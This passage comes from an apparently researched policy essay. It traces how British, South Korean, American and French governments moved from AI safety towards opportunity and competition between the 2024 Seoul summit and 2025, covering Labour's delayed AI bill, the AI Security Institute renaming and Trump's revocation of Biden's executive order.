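Who had to agree to each text helps explain the apparent contradiction. Governments that wanted different things from AI had to agree on the Declaration, and adding a goal is usually an easy way to win consent. They could include innovation without giving up safety. The sixteen companies had to agree on only one subject, and some of them already had documents that could serve as a model.

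The hosts also had different priorities, and each could claim success. Donelan said at the close that Seoul had begun "Phase Two" of the safety agenda, in which companies and countries would set thresholds. Lee said that 27 nations and the EU had established safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance, and talked about sharing successful examples of low-power chips.

In the Declaration, the leaders "note" the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which in diplomatic language is weaker than "welcome", the word they use for the updated AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The leaders did not adopt the companies' thresholds as a standard or offer to enforce them. The summit's most precise safety rules were therefore ones that companies would write for themselves, and governments would find it hard to insist on them if the companies later lost interest.

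### South Korea's interests and the companies' interests

South Korea had clear economic reasons to want a wider agenda. The day before the summit, Yoon's science adviser, Park Sang-wook, said it would help the country become one of the world's top three AI powers (The Asia Business Daily, *Presidential Office*). Ministers recommended low-power chips on environmental grounds, but the recommendation also suited South Korea, which has a large chip industry.

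Economics was probably not the only reason. Park expected South Korea to gain influence by leading the debate on digital rules, and Yoon had been promoting such rules at the United Nations and at universities abroad. Korean officials had an incentive to exaggerate their part in the summit's outcome. But Lee's statement in April and Yoon's at Bletchley called for innovation and shared benefits well before Korean officials could claim credit for the result.

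Other governments wanted something similar. According to *AI Safety* (2024), the members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, adopted a declaration in late 2023 that was already more pro-innovation than the Bletchley declaration. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) suggested that institutes working on AI's benefits as well as its safety might appeal more to developing countries. They cited India, where much of the discussion was about health, education and agriculture. A government with no frontier developer of its own can do little about how OpenAI tests a model, but it can gain a great deal from access to computing and training. This may explain why "inclusivity" appealed to so many of the countries that signed the ministers' text.

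The other possible explanation is that the companies preferred voluntary promises to law, because the commitments let them choose their own thresholds and carried no penalty. Signing could also make legislation seem less urgent, and the ministry's reply to Computer Weekly suggests it did in Britain, at least for a while.

But neither host was close to passing a law that the promises could have replaced. Sunak had decided against one in 2023, and South Korea's draft AI law had failed to pass before the summit, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024*. The European Union had already approved its AI Act, which the companies could not avoid by signing the Seoul commitments. Some people connected with the signatories also spoke in favour of regulation. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, said the commitments helped to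 lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation", and IBM's privacy chief called for effective regulation. Such remarks are easy to make in a government press release, so they are weak evidence of what the companies said in private.

There is good evidence that South Korea asked for the broader agenda, but little evidence that AI developers did. A preference for voluntary promises would not explain the change, because the companies could have made the same promises at a summit devoted entirely to safety. Tom Lue of Google DeepMind praised "focused international Safety Summits" on the day that leaders adopted the three goals. Nick Clegg of Meta was closer to the Korean position, saying that safety and innovation had to go together. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, was pleased that Britain and the industry had turned since Bletchley towards problems such as disinformation and bias, but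 he was still talking about safety, since he wanted governments to worry about more likely harms.

### Before the elections and DeepSeek

News of the coming British election overshadowed the summit, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. Governments widened the agenda in May 2024, before Labour took office, Trump won the US election or DeepSeek released R1, so none of these events can have caused the change.

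They may still have caused what came later, because the change at Seoul was limited. Governments kept safety as a goal while adding others, and their ministers described the worst dangers in more detail than before. A government could have spent the next year working on risk thresholds and still followed the Seoul texts.

France was already planning a broader summit. French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of its five topics, and Macron had recently described an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. Allen and Adamson inferred that these subjects would probably receive more attention than safety, which the French might treat as one part of governance.

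## Britain under Labour: the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Labour won the British general election of 4 July 2024 after promising stricter rules for AI developers than the Conservatives had been willing to make. In January 2025, Keir Starmer's government published a plan to build computing centres, attract investment and use AI throughout the public sector. The same month, ministers said they would still regulate the most powerful models, but they had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

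### The promised bill

Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had made the promise in opposition, as the Bletchley summit was ending. According to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), Labour would force companies to report before training models above a certain capability level, and to run safety tests with independent oversight. The Conservatives had no such plans, and a month later Michelle Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a group of MPs, that she did not expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament. But by April 2024, according to *The future of UK AI regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Kennedys, the Financial Times was reporting that officials had begun to explore rules for the most powerful models.

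Labour campaigned in 2024 for both AI regulation and economic growth. In its manifesto, it promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This promise appears in the chapter *Kickstart economic growth*, shortly after promises to support the AI industry and remove planning barriers to data centres. In the same paragraph as the regulation promise, Labour also promised a new office to help regulators approve new technologies faster.

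The day after the election, the newsletter Transformer predicted that the law would mostly formalise companies' existing voluntary promises. On 17 July the King read out the new government's legislative plans. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not name a bill. Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected one.

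Kyle explained his plans at a hearing on 3 December 2024, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). He doubted that any politician could justify on television leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code among the companies. But he also assured companies that he was "not changing the voluntary code itself", only giving it legal force. This was a real change, because a company that broke its promises would then be breaking the law, but it was still less than Kyle had promised in 2023. He would also make the AI Safety Institute independent of ministers, so that none of them, including him, could interfere with it.

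The government repeated its commitment in January 2025. It agreed with MPs that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules, according to a news item from SCL, a society for technology lawyers (*UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025).

In February ministers became vaguer. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Viscount Camrose, the Conservatives' former AI minister, complained that Labour "continues to say very little about what it will do". The science minister, Patrick Vallance, answered that the government remained committed to legislation and was still refining its proposals. The next day an MP asked him whether Donald Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI had affected the drafting of the bill. Vallance replied that there was "no Bill at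 the moment", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025).

The bill's subject also kept changing. In April, Vallance said it would focus on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, according to *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist* (Hersey, 2025). In June, Kyle postponed it by at least a year in favour of a larger bill that would also cover copyright, according to Tech Monitor, which cites The Guardian. In July, Vallance told the House of Lords that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this" (Parallel Parliament). Kyle had once called Sunak an "inaction man" for saying that Britain would not rush to regulate. One peer was still arguing for an AI bill in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

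Ministers said the bill was delayed because AI was changing quickly and they needed to get the law right. Others suspected American pressure. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said its members had asked Vallance whether the bill was missing because Vance and Elon Musk had criticised Europe's approach to AI, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* noted that the media had linked the delay to Britain's wish to avoid American tariffs.

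The timing supports this suspicion but does not prove it. Ministers were promising a prompt consultation in mid-January and had become evasive three weeks after Trump took office, but Kyle had already reduced the bill to a legal version of the voluntary code before then. The best evidence from a minister is Vallance's remark at the February hearing that it was "pretty pointless ending up with completely bespoke regulation in one country", since AI is a global business. If ministers believed that, the new American government's hostility to regulation made a British law less useful even without any threat over trade.

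### The fifty recommendations

In his first week in office, Kyle asked Matt Clifford, the technology investor who had advised Sunak, to write the plan. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) made 50 recommendations when it came out on 13 January 2025. The government responded the same day, agreeing to 47 of them and partly agreeing to two, which concerned a collection of British media for training AI and visas for foreign graduates. It responded to the last, on copyright law, by pointing to a consultation. Agreement often committed ministers to little. For example, they agreed to a recommendation to recruit a few elite researchers from abroad, but promised only to consider how this could be done.

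The best-known target is Clifford's recommendation to expand the capacity of the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies, at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected each pound spent on AI chips to buy eight times more computing by then, so the chips for a twentyfold expansion would cost about two and a half times as much. But he also assumed that the computing AI requires would grow fourfold every year, or twentyfold in little more than two years. The public machines were therefore never likely to rival those of the leading developers. Clifford expected them to be the smallest part of Britain's computing power and wanted private companies to build much of the rest.

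Some of the private data centres would go in "AI Growth Zones", areas where the government would speed up planning permission and connections to clean power. Clifford suggested former industrial towns and parts of coastal Scotland that already had energy capacity. The government chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first zone, provided it could find a private partner. The data centre there would start with 100 megawatts of power and might grow to 500.

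Clifford proposed a method for public services called "Scan, Pilot, Scale", in which officials look for useful AI tools, try them on a small scale, and spread the ones that work. As examples, he cited some teachers who were using AI for lesson planning and marking, which took them more than 15 hours a week, and a £21 million fund that was helping hospitals use it to read chest scans for lung cancer. He also wrote that wider use of AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. He took this figure from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, so it warrants some caution.

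Clifford's most ambitious proposal was a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to help create "national champions" at the frontier of AI. The unit could invest in companies, offer them computing sites and public data, and help them recruit from abroad. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how companies governed frontier AI. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" and the best state partner for companies building the most advanced models.

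Safety is a small part of the plan. Clifford recommended that the government continue to fund and expand the AI Safety Institute, praising it as the first such institute to test frontier models before release. He also thought it "essential to act quickly" to clarify how Britain would regulate these models, so the plan gave ministers no reason to delay the bill. But he did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, and presented safety mainly as a way to win the public's trust and attract good researchers.

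He was more specific about countering too much caution, recommending that regulators report each year on how they had helped innovation. If that did not work, he said, ministers should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could license trials of AI products even where they conflicted with a regulator's existing rules.

### Starmer, Kyle and Sunak

Starmer began his foreword to the government's response by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". He listed earlier diagnosis of disease, shorter hospital waiting lists, personalised lessons and the detection of potholes as examples. In his October 2023 speech, Sunak had praised similar uses of AI in hospitals and government offices, but said the responsible thing was to address people's fears first.

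Sunak said leaders had a responsibility to take the risks of AI seriously. Starmer wrote of AI that "it is our responsibility to harness it and make it work for working people." Kyle, in his own foreword to the plan, said Britain had a "particular responsibility" to lead in seizing AI's opportunities, "as we have done on AI safety", treating safety as something Britain had already achieved.

In the two forewords, the danger is that Britain will lose to other countries. Kyle warned that Britain "risks falling behind" the United States and China. Starmer predicted that some countries would make breakthroughs and others would have to buy them, and wrote that "this race is speeding up and we must continue to move fast". Sunak had also wanted Britain to benefit from AI, but he saw the race between developers as a reason for governments to check the developers' work.

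Some of this contrast comes from the occasions. Sunak was preparing for a safety summit, while Starmer and Kyle were introducing an economic plan. The Conservative white paper of March 2023 is a fairer comparison. In it, Donelan used the phrase "AI superpower", as Starmer did in 2025. Starmer's government had mostly revived an older Conservative framing. Kyle also still sounded like Sunak at times. Six weeks before the plan came out, he praised Sunak for creating the institute and warned MPs about the "potency" of frontier AI.

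### The same adviser for safety and opportunity

Clifford had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit. Six days after it, he told MPs that developers would release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times the investment behind GPT-4, according to a UK Parliament transcript. He repeated Sunak's observation that this was the "calm before the storm".

He made a similar forecast in the Action Plan. Developers were training frontier models with 10,000 times more computing power than in 2019, and he expected comparable growth by 2029. In 2023 he had used the prospect of rapid progress to explain why governments needed to understand the risks, but in 2025 he used it to argue that Britain should invest. His reasoning, that underinvesting seemed much riskier than investing too much, was similar to Sunak's reasoning about extinction.

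A change of advisers therefore cannot fully explain the change of framing. Ian Hogarth also stayed as chair of the institute, and Vallance had been the government's chief scientific adviser under the Conservatives. Clifford was already an investor when he worked for Sunak, and told MPs in 2023 that he had been investing in new technology for 12 years. The clearest difference is that Sunak asked him to help with a safety summit, while Kyle asked him for a plan for AI's opportunities. Clifford may also have changed his mind about the risks, but he does not say so in the plan.

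### From "safety" to "security"

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, where Britain had declined to sign the final statement. The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

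Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". His statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), said the new name reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on", and Hogarth made the same point. They were right about the main priorities, but Kyle removed the study of bias from the institute's stated purpose. Sunak had said in October 2023 that it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

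In a letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination by AI. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. His complaint has some force, because supporting new ways to reduce bias is not the same as examining the leading models for it.

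The institute's testing of frontier models appears to have continued. Vallance told MPs three days before the change that it was "going ahead exactly as it always has". Kyle ordered the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open ones, which anyone can download. He did not name DeepSeek, but the company had released its open model R1 a few weeks earlier. He also told Parliament that some risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. The ministers gave no number of tests, but their descriptions suggest a slightly wider programme of testing, with more work on crime.

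The new name is therefore poor evidence that Britain had stopped worrying about extreme risks. Many critics of the Bletchley summit had complained that such risks drew attention away from discrimination and other present harms. Kyle kept the extreme risks and dropped the subject those critics cared about. He did present the work differently, writing to Onwurah that Britain could not seize AI's opportunities unless it reduced the risks, though Sunak had made a similar argument in 2023.

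The institute's legal position is better evidence of a retreat. The government had said in January that it intended to establish the institute in law, and Kyle wanted to protect it from interference by ministers. The AI Security Institute now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Without that law, its staff still needed the companies' permission to test unreleased models.

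### Agreements with developers

On the day he renamed the institute, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic, negotiated by the new Sovereign AI unit. They would share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped the company's assistant, Claude, could help government agencies, and said Anthropic would continue to work with the institute on testing. The government said it wanted similar agreements with other leading companies. It signed one with OpenAI in July 2025 and one with Google DeepMind in December.

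These agreements made AI developers more important to Starmer's government, which wanted their investment, their tools for public services and their help in building a British AI industry, as well as their permission to test models. In January it had said that companies had announced more than £25 billion of investment in British data centres since July 2024. Ministers hoping for more such announcements had a reason to avoid arguing with the companies about regulation.

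That is a motive for delay, but a record of a company asking for delay would be stronger evidence. Kyle's proposal would also have placed little extra burden on the leading developers, because it would have enforced promises they had already made. He made a point of telling the developers this when he described the proposal to MPs.

### What the change of government explains

Labour's shift towards opportunity was not what the parties' election promises suggested, which was that a Labour government would regulate developers more than Sunak had. The new government at first said it would do so, then moved towards opportunity while keeping the promise, and only later postponed the bill.

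Labour's victory helps explain the Action Plan. The party had made growth its first mission and blamed the Conservatives in its manifesto for flat wages and productivity. Clifford wrote that he could hardly imagine Britain achieving the highest sustained growth in the G7, the government's stated aim, without AI. He also mentioned the government's tight finances, which made AI's promise of cheaper public services attractive. Critch and Luke, in *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work*, see the policy as part of Labour's search for growth and a more efficient state, but doubt that Britain has the energy and computing infrastructure for it.

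Kyle commissioned the plan in July 2024, four months before Trump won the American election. DeepSeek released R1 a week after the plan was published. Neither event can explain why he commissioned it, but both could have affected the bill, because ministers were still promising a consultation in January 2025 and became evasive in February.

The bill was also easy to postpone. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie supports such a law but argues that the case for it in 2024 relied heavily on what future models might do. Developers were already letting the institute test their models, so ministers could point to a working system and delay the law without immediate harm. Data centres and shorter waiting lists offered benefits that voters might notice before the next election.

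## The United States from Biden's safety order to Trump's action plan

Britain's Labour ministers put off regulating AI for more than a year while still promising to do it. The United States changed course much faster. On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, Donald Trump revoked the executive order on AI safety that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Not everything in Trump's policy was new, though. Biden's officials had spent much of his last year in office talking about competition with China and the electricity that data centres would need.

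### Voluntary promises and compulsory reports

Biden began by asking companies for voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) included bias among the risks to be addressed. The companies agreed to report publicly on their models' effects on fairness and to prioritize research on avoiding discrimination.

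Eight more companies joined in September 2023, when officials called the promises a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

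On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order instructs federal departments without needing a vote in Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as easily. Biden began by writing that AI had potential for "both promise and peril", then set out eight principles. The first was safety, and the others included innovation, support for workers, civil rights and privacy.

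The strictest part of the order required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and how the models had performed when testers tried to make them behave dangerously. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defence. He defined dual-use foundation models as large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His examples were helping people without expertise to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

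Until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any cluster of computers that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Running constantly at that speed, a cluster would reach the main threshold in 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days. Officials could therefore learn which companies were able to train such a model before any had done so.

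Biden's order went further than Sunak's approach, which had relied on the companies' consent. But the order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model, even one that had done badly in the tests.

Biden also wanted an economic advantage. He promised to attract foreign AI researchers to the United States, "not just to study, but to stay", so that Americans would make the technologies of the future. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. But he also wrote that American leadership meant building safeguards and promoting them abroad, as well as making technological advances.

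### Harris's wider definition of safety

Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London. The Bletchley summit had opened that day, and she was to join it the next morning. Her *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) accepted that AI-made bioweapons and huge cyberattacks were called "existential" threats because they could endanger humanity's existence. She argued that other threats also felt existential to the people they harmed. Her examples included an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father imprisoned because facial recognition wrongly identified him. She also asked whether a flood of AI-made disinformation was not existential for democracy.

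Harris concluded that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats against individuals and institutions. She announced the American AI Safety Institute in the same speech. She was blunter than Sunak about companies, saying that without strong government oversight some of them put profit before the public's safety. She called on Congress to pass laws.

This was a good answer to the organisations that had complained to Sunak that week that extreme risks were crowding out present ones. But it used the word "existential" very loosely. Wrongful imprisonment is a grave injustice, but the remedy is civil rights law and police procedure, and testing what a model knows about viruses does nothing to prevent it. The wider definition also created a political problem that became clear only later. Americans disagree far more about how government should deal with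 bias and misinformation than about whether it should stop terrorists making bioweapons. Once "AI safety" covered both, opponents of rules on bias had a reason to be suspicious of the whole subject.

### China and electricity before the election

Congress did not pass the laws Harris wanted. Instead, two Democratic and two Republican senators, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, held nine private forums with more than 150 experts. In May 2024 they published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a list of recommendations for their colleagues. Their clearest request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, a figure they took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. According to Ritchie and colleagues, that commission had warned in 2021 that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and had advised caution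 about regulation. So the idea of AI as a race was respectable in Washington well before ChatGPT.

Chuck Schumer, the Democrat who led the Senate and the working group, said that "innovation must be our north star". In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he said the money would secure "America's dominance in AI". He tried to present safety as a form of innovation by distinguishing "transformational" innovation, such as a cure for cancer, from "sustainable" innovation, meaning safeguards against bias, job losses and other harm.

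The senators did consider extreme dangers. They mentioned "doomsday scenarios" in their introduction, asked for money for the AI Safety Institute, and wanted committees to work out when the law should require tests before a model's release. They also asked their colleagues to estimate how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it would be. Their spending target was specific, but on these dangers they asked for more study. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, written for an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the document, and The Hill also considered it light on specific regulation.

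The White House put more weight on rivalry as the election approached. On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the vote, Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not act quickly. He told officials to speed up permits for data centres and power lines, bring in skilled foreigners faster, and protect American AI companies from spies. Biden never named China, but most of the memorandum concerns how to outcompete China, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

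Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told military officers that "our lead is not guaranteed" in his *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He warned that America could have the best team but lose because it had not put that team on the field. He thought the country might need to add hundreds of gigawatts of clean power within a few years. CSIS compared this with total American generating capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts and calculated that AI might come to use up to a quarter of the country's electricity.

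Sullivan still wanted tests, and he defended them as a way to win. He argued that people are slow to adopt a new tool when they are uncertain about it, so officials who trust a model will use it sooner, just as safety standards once allowed trains to run faster. Biden's memorandum accordingly gave the AI Safety Institute its clearest instructions yet. The institute was to become the developers' main government contact for testing. Within 180 days, it was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, models acting on their own and, where appropriate, discrimination and bias.

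Like Sunak, Sullivan defended safety partly as a way to compete. But if safety is valuable because it speeds adoption, there is no obvious reason to run a test that would delay an important model. A government that cared only about speed could accept most of Sullivan's speech and still drop the tests.

On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, Biden took his last major step on AI, an order on building data centres and clean power plants. His main argument, in the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), was that building AI at home would help keep powerful future systems from adversaries. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added that data centres in the United States would make it easier to develop AI safely.

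Harris's statement on this order shows how far the emphasis had moved, even without a change of government. *Statement by the Vice President on the Executive Order* (2025) recalled her London speech and its vision of AI in the public interest. It said that to realise that vision it was "imperative that the United States remain the global leader on AI", and that the new order would maintain the country's "competitive advantage". Harris was now presenting the London speech as a reason to build AI infrastructure. This does not prove that she had changed her mind about the risks, since an order about power supplies invites such language.

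### What Trump revoked and what replaced it

Trump cancelled Biden's safety order in a long list of revocations, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Federal agencies had already finished all the work due within the order's first 270 days, and the cancellation did not erase guidance that developers had already read and used. The largest practical loss was companies' duty to report, which was meant to continue for as long as they trained new models.

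Three days later, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which fills barely two pages of the Federal Register (2025). He declared it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "safe" appears only in the title of the order he had revoked. Trump told officials to find everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy. He gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

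Meanwhile, the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kraus (2025) reports in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the center was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so the change went further than Britain's renaming. That is a task for trade negotiators and has little to do with testing whether a model can help someone make a virus.

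The AI Action Plan appeared in July 2025, around the time of a Washington event called "Winning the AI Race". The plan included a section titled "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" and argued that AI was too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It also objected that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome rules or "cultural agendas". At the event, Trump said the United States would add at least as much electric capacity as China, and signed an order to speed up environmental permits for data centres.

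Compulsory reporting ended with Biden's order, but Trump kept the institute and the voluntary testing for dangerous capabilities that Biden had assigned to it in October 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses the institute, announced new agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* therefore overstates the change when it says the administration spent its first year dismantling "every meaningful AI safety effort" that Biden had built. Kraus, who is critical of the retreat from safety, also acknowledges that the plan addresses some of AI's risks.

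### How "AI safety" became a partisan term

Trump also gave an ideological reason for the change. He wrote in his January order that to keep its lead, America must develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He later signed a separate order against "woke AI". Some Republicans had come to believe that "AI safety" was a polite name for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, accused an AI non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called Biden-era censorship around race and gender.

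The suspicion had some basis in what Democrats had written. Biden had devoted one of his eight principles to "equity and civil rights", citing his earlier order on racial equity. Harris had included disinformation in her definition of safety. The Commerce Department's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies used, dealt with misinformation, diversity and climate change, and the Action Plan recommended removing all three.

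But the rules that affected frontier developers most directly had almost nothing to do with bias. Until the government wrote its own testing standards, Biden's reporting duty specifically required the results of any tests on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence events, and models copying themselves. A Republican president could have kept that duty and cancelled everything Biden had written about equity. Peter Kyle separated these issues in a similar way at the British institute. The complaint about ideology therefore explains why Trump wanted to change Biden's policy, but it does not explain well why he dropped the reporting duty.

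The two parties did not divide neatly over AI regulation. The Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young had endorsed the recommendations on pre-release tests and artificial general intelligence eight months before Trump took office. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, supported a federal moratorium on most state AI laws when Congress considered one in 2025, although he had signed one of the country's main state AI laws the year before. Republican-controlled Texas and Utah passed their own AI laws. Republicans objected most to the phrase "AI safety" and to federal rules they associated with Biden, and much less to AI rules in general.

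### Investors and developers

In Biden's White House, Sullivan had presented the strategy on AI and national security. Trump asked three officials to lead work on the action plan: his science adviser, his national security adviser, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who held the new post of Special Advisor for AI and Crypto.

Prominent investors had also made their case to politicians before the election. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, took part in the Senate's forum on innovation in October 2023. So did Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. Since the senators heard from people with such different aims, attending the forum is weak evidence of influence. Sacks's appointment is much better evidence, because it allowed him to help write the policy.

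AI investors and frontier developers share some interests, such as cheap electricity and quick permits, and investors own large parts of many developers, but the two groups stand to lose different things from regulation. Biden's reporting duty fell on the few companies able to train the largest models. Most of these had already promised to test their models, so the extra burden was fairly small, and a good relationship with government testers could reassure customers. An investor with stakes in dozens of young companies gains nothing from that reassurance and may fear that a rule for the largest models will later spread to smaller ones.

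By January 2025, the developers had signed Biden's voluntary commitments, and a senior official had told reporters in October 2024 that companies had agreed to let the institute test new models before release. This does not suggest that they were desperate for Trump to end Biden's system, but companies may cooperate with a government in power without being enthusiastic about its policies. The advice that companies sent Trump's officials for the action plan is a better guide to what they wanted. Kraus counts industry pressure among the causes of the wider retreat from safety, but the lobbying he describes in most detail took place in Europe.

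### What the election explains

The American case is the strongest evidence that elections caused the change from safety to opportunity. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, so he cannot have been responding to anything that happened during his term. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, but an influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment" only after it had caused a record fall in the value of the American chipmaker Nvidia. R1 may have made the action plan more urgent, but it cannot explain the revocation. The new policy also reflected party politics more than commercial concerns. For example, it called for deleting references to climate change from a guide to managing AI's risks, which neither a rival's model nor a shortage of growth would lead a government to do.

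Harris also seems unlikely to have done the same if she had won. Nothing in her statement of January 2025 or in Biden's last order suggests that either wanted to end the reporting duty or turn the institute against foreign regulation, so both changes probably resulted from the election.

American politicians wanted to dominate AI well before Trump returned to office. Schumer had used the word "dominance" eight months before Trump did, for a programme that Republicans supported. Biden had ordered faster permits for data centres, and Sullivan had told officers that America might lose its lead. Trump left Biden's infrastructure order in force for six months, then revoked it on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with his own measures to build data centres faster. A Harris administration would very likely have emphasised competition with China too, though it would have continued to present safety tests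 as part of how to win.

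## France, the European Union and the Paris summit of February 2025

The French government turned away from the safety framing a year before Donald Trump won the American election in November 2024. In November 2023, less than three weeks after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict European rules for the kind of model the Declaration addressed. By May 2024, France had named its own meeting the "AI Action Summit". The European Commission had used some of the strongest safety language in Europe in 2023, but by the time its president spoke in Paris, it talked mainly about winning a race.

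### France and the European AI Act

The dispute in 2023 was over the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. The Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because the company that makes one does not know what its customers will do with it.

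France at first proposed that the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). It made the proposal in May 2022, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. The systems' makers would have had "proportionate and tailored" duties, including helping companies that built products on these systems to comply. France argued that this shared responsibility fairly, and its examples were image and speech recognition, so it was not thinking about catastrophic risks. A country holding the presidency has to find wording that others will accept, so the text is an imperfect record of what France itself wanted.

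In 2022, Cédric O, then the French minister for digital affairs, told a conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." He was willing to accept different rules in Europe and America to get it. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, contrasts this position with what he did after leaving office.

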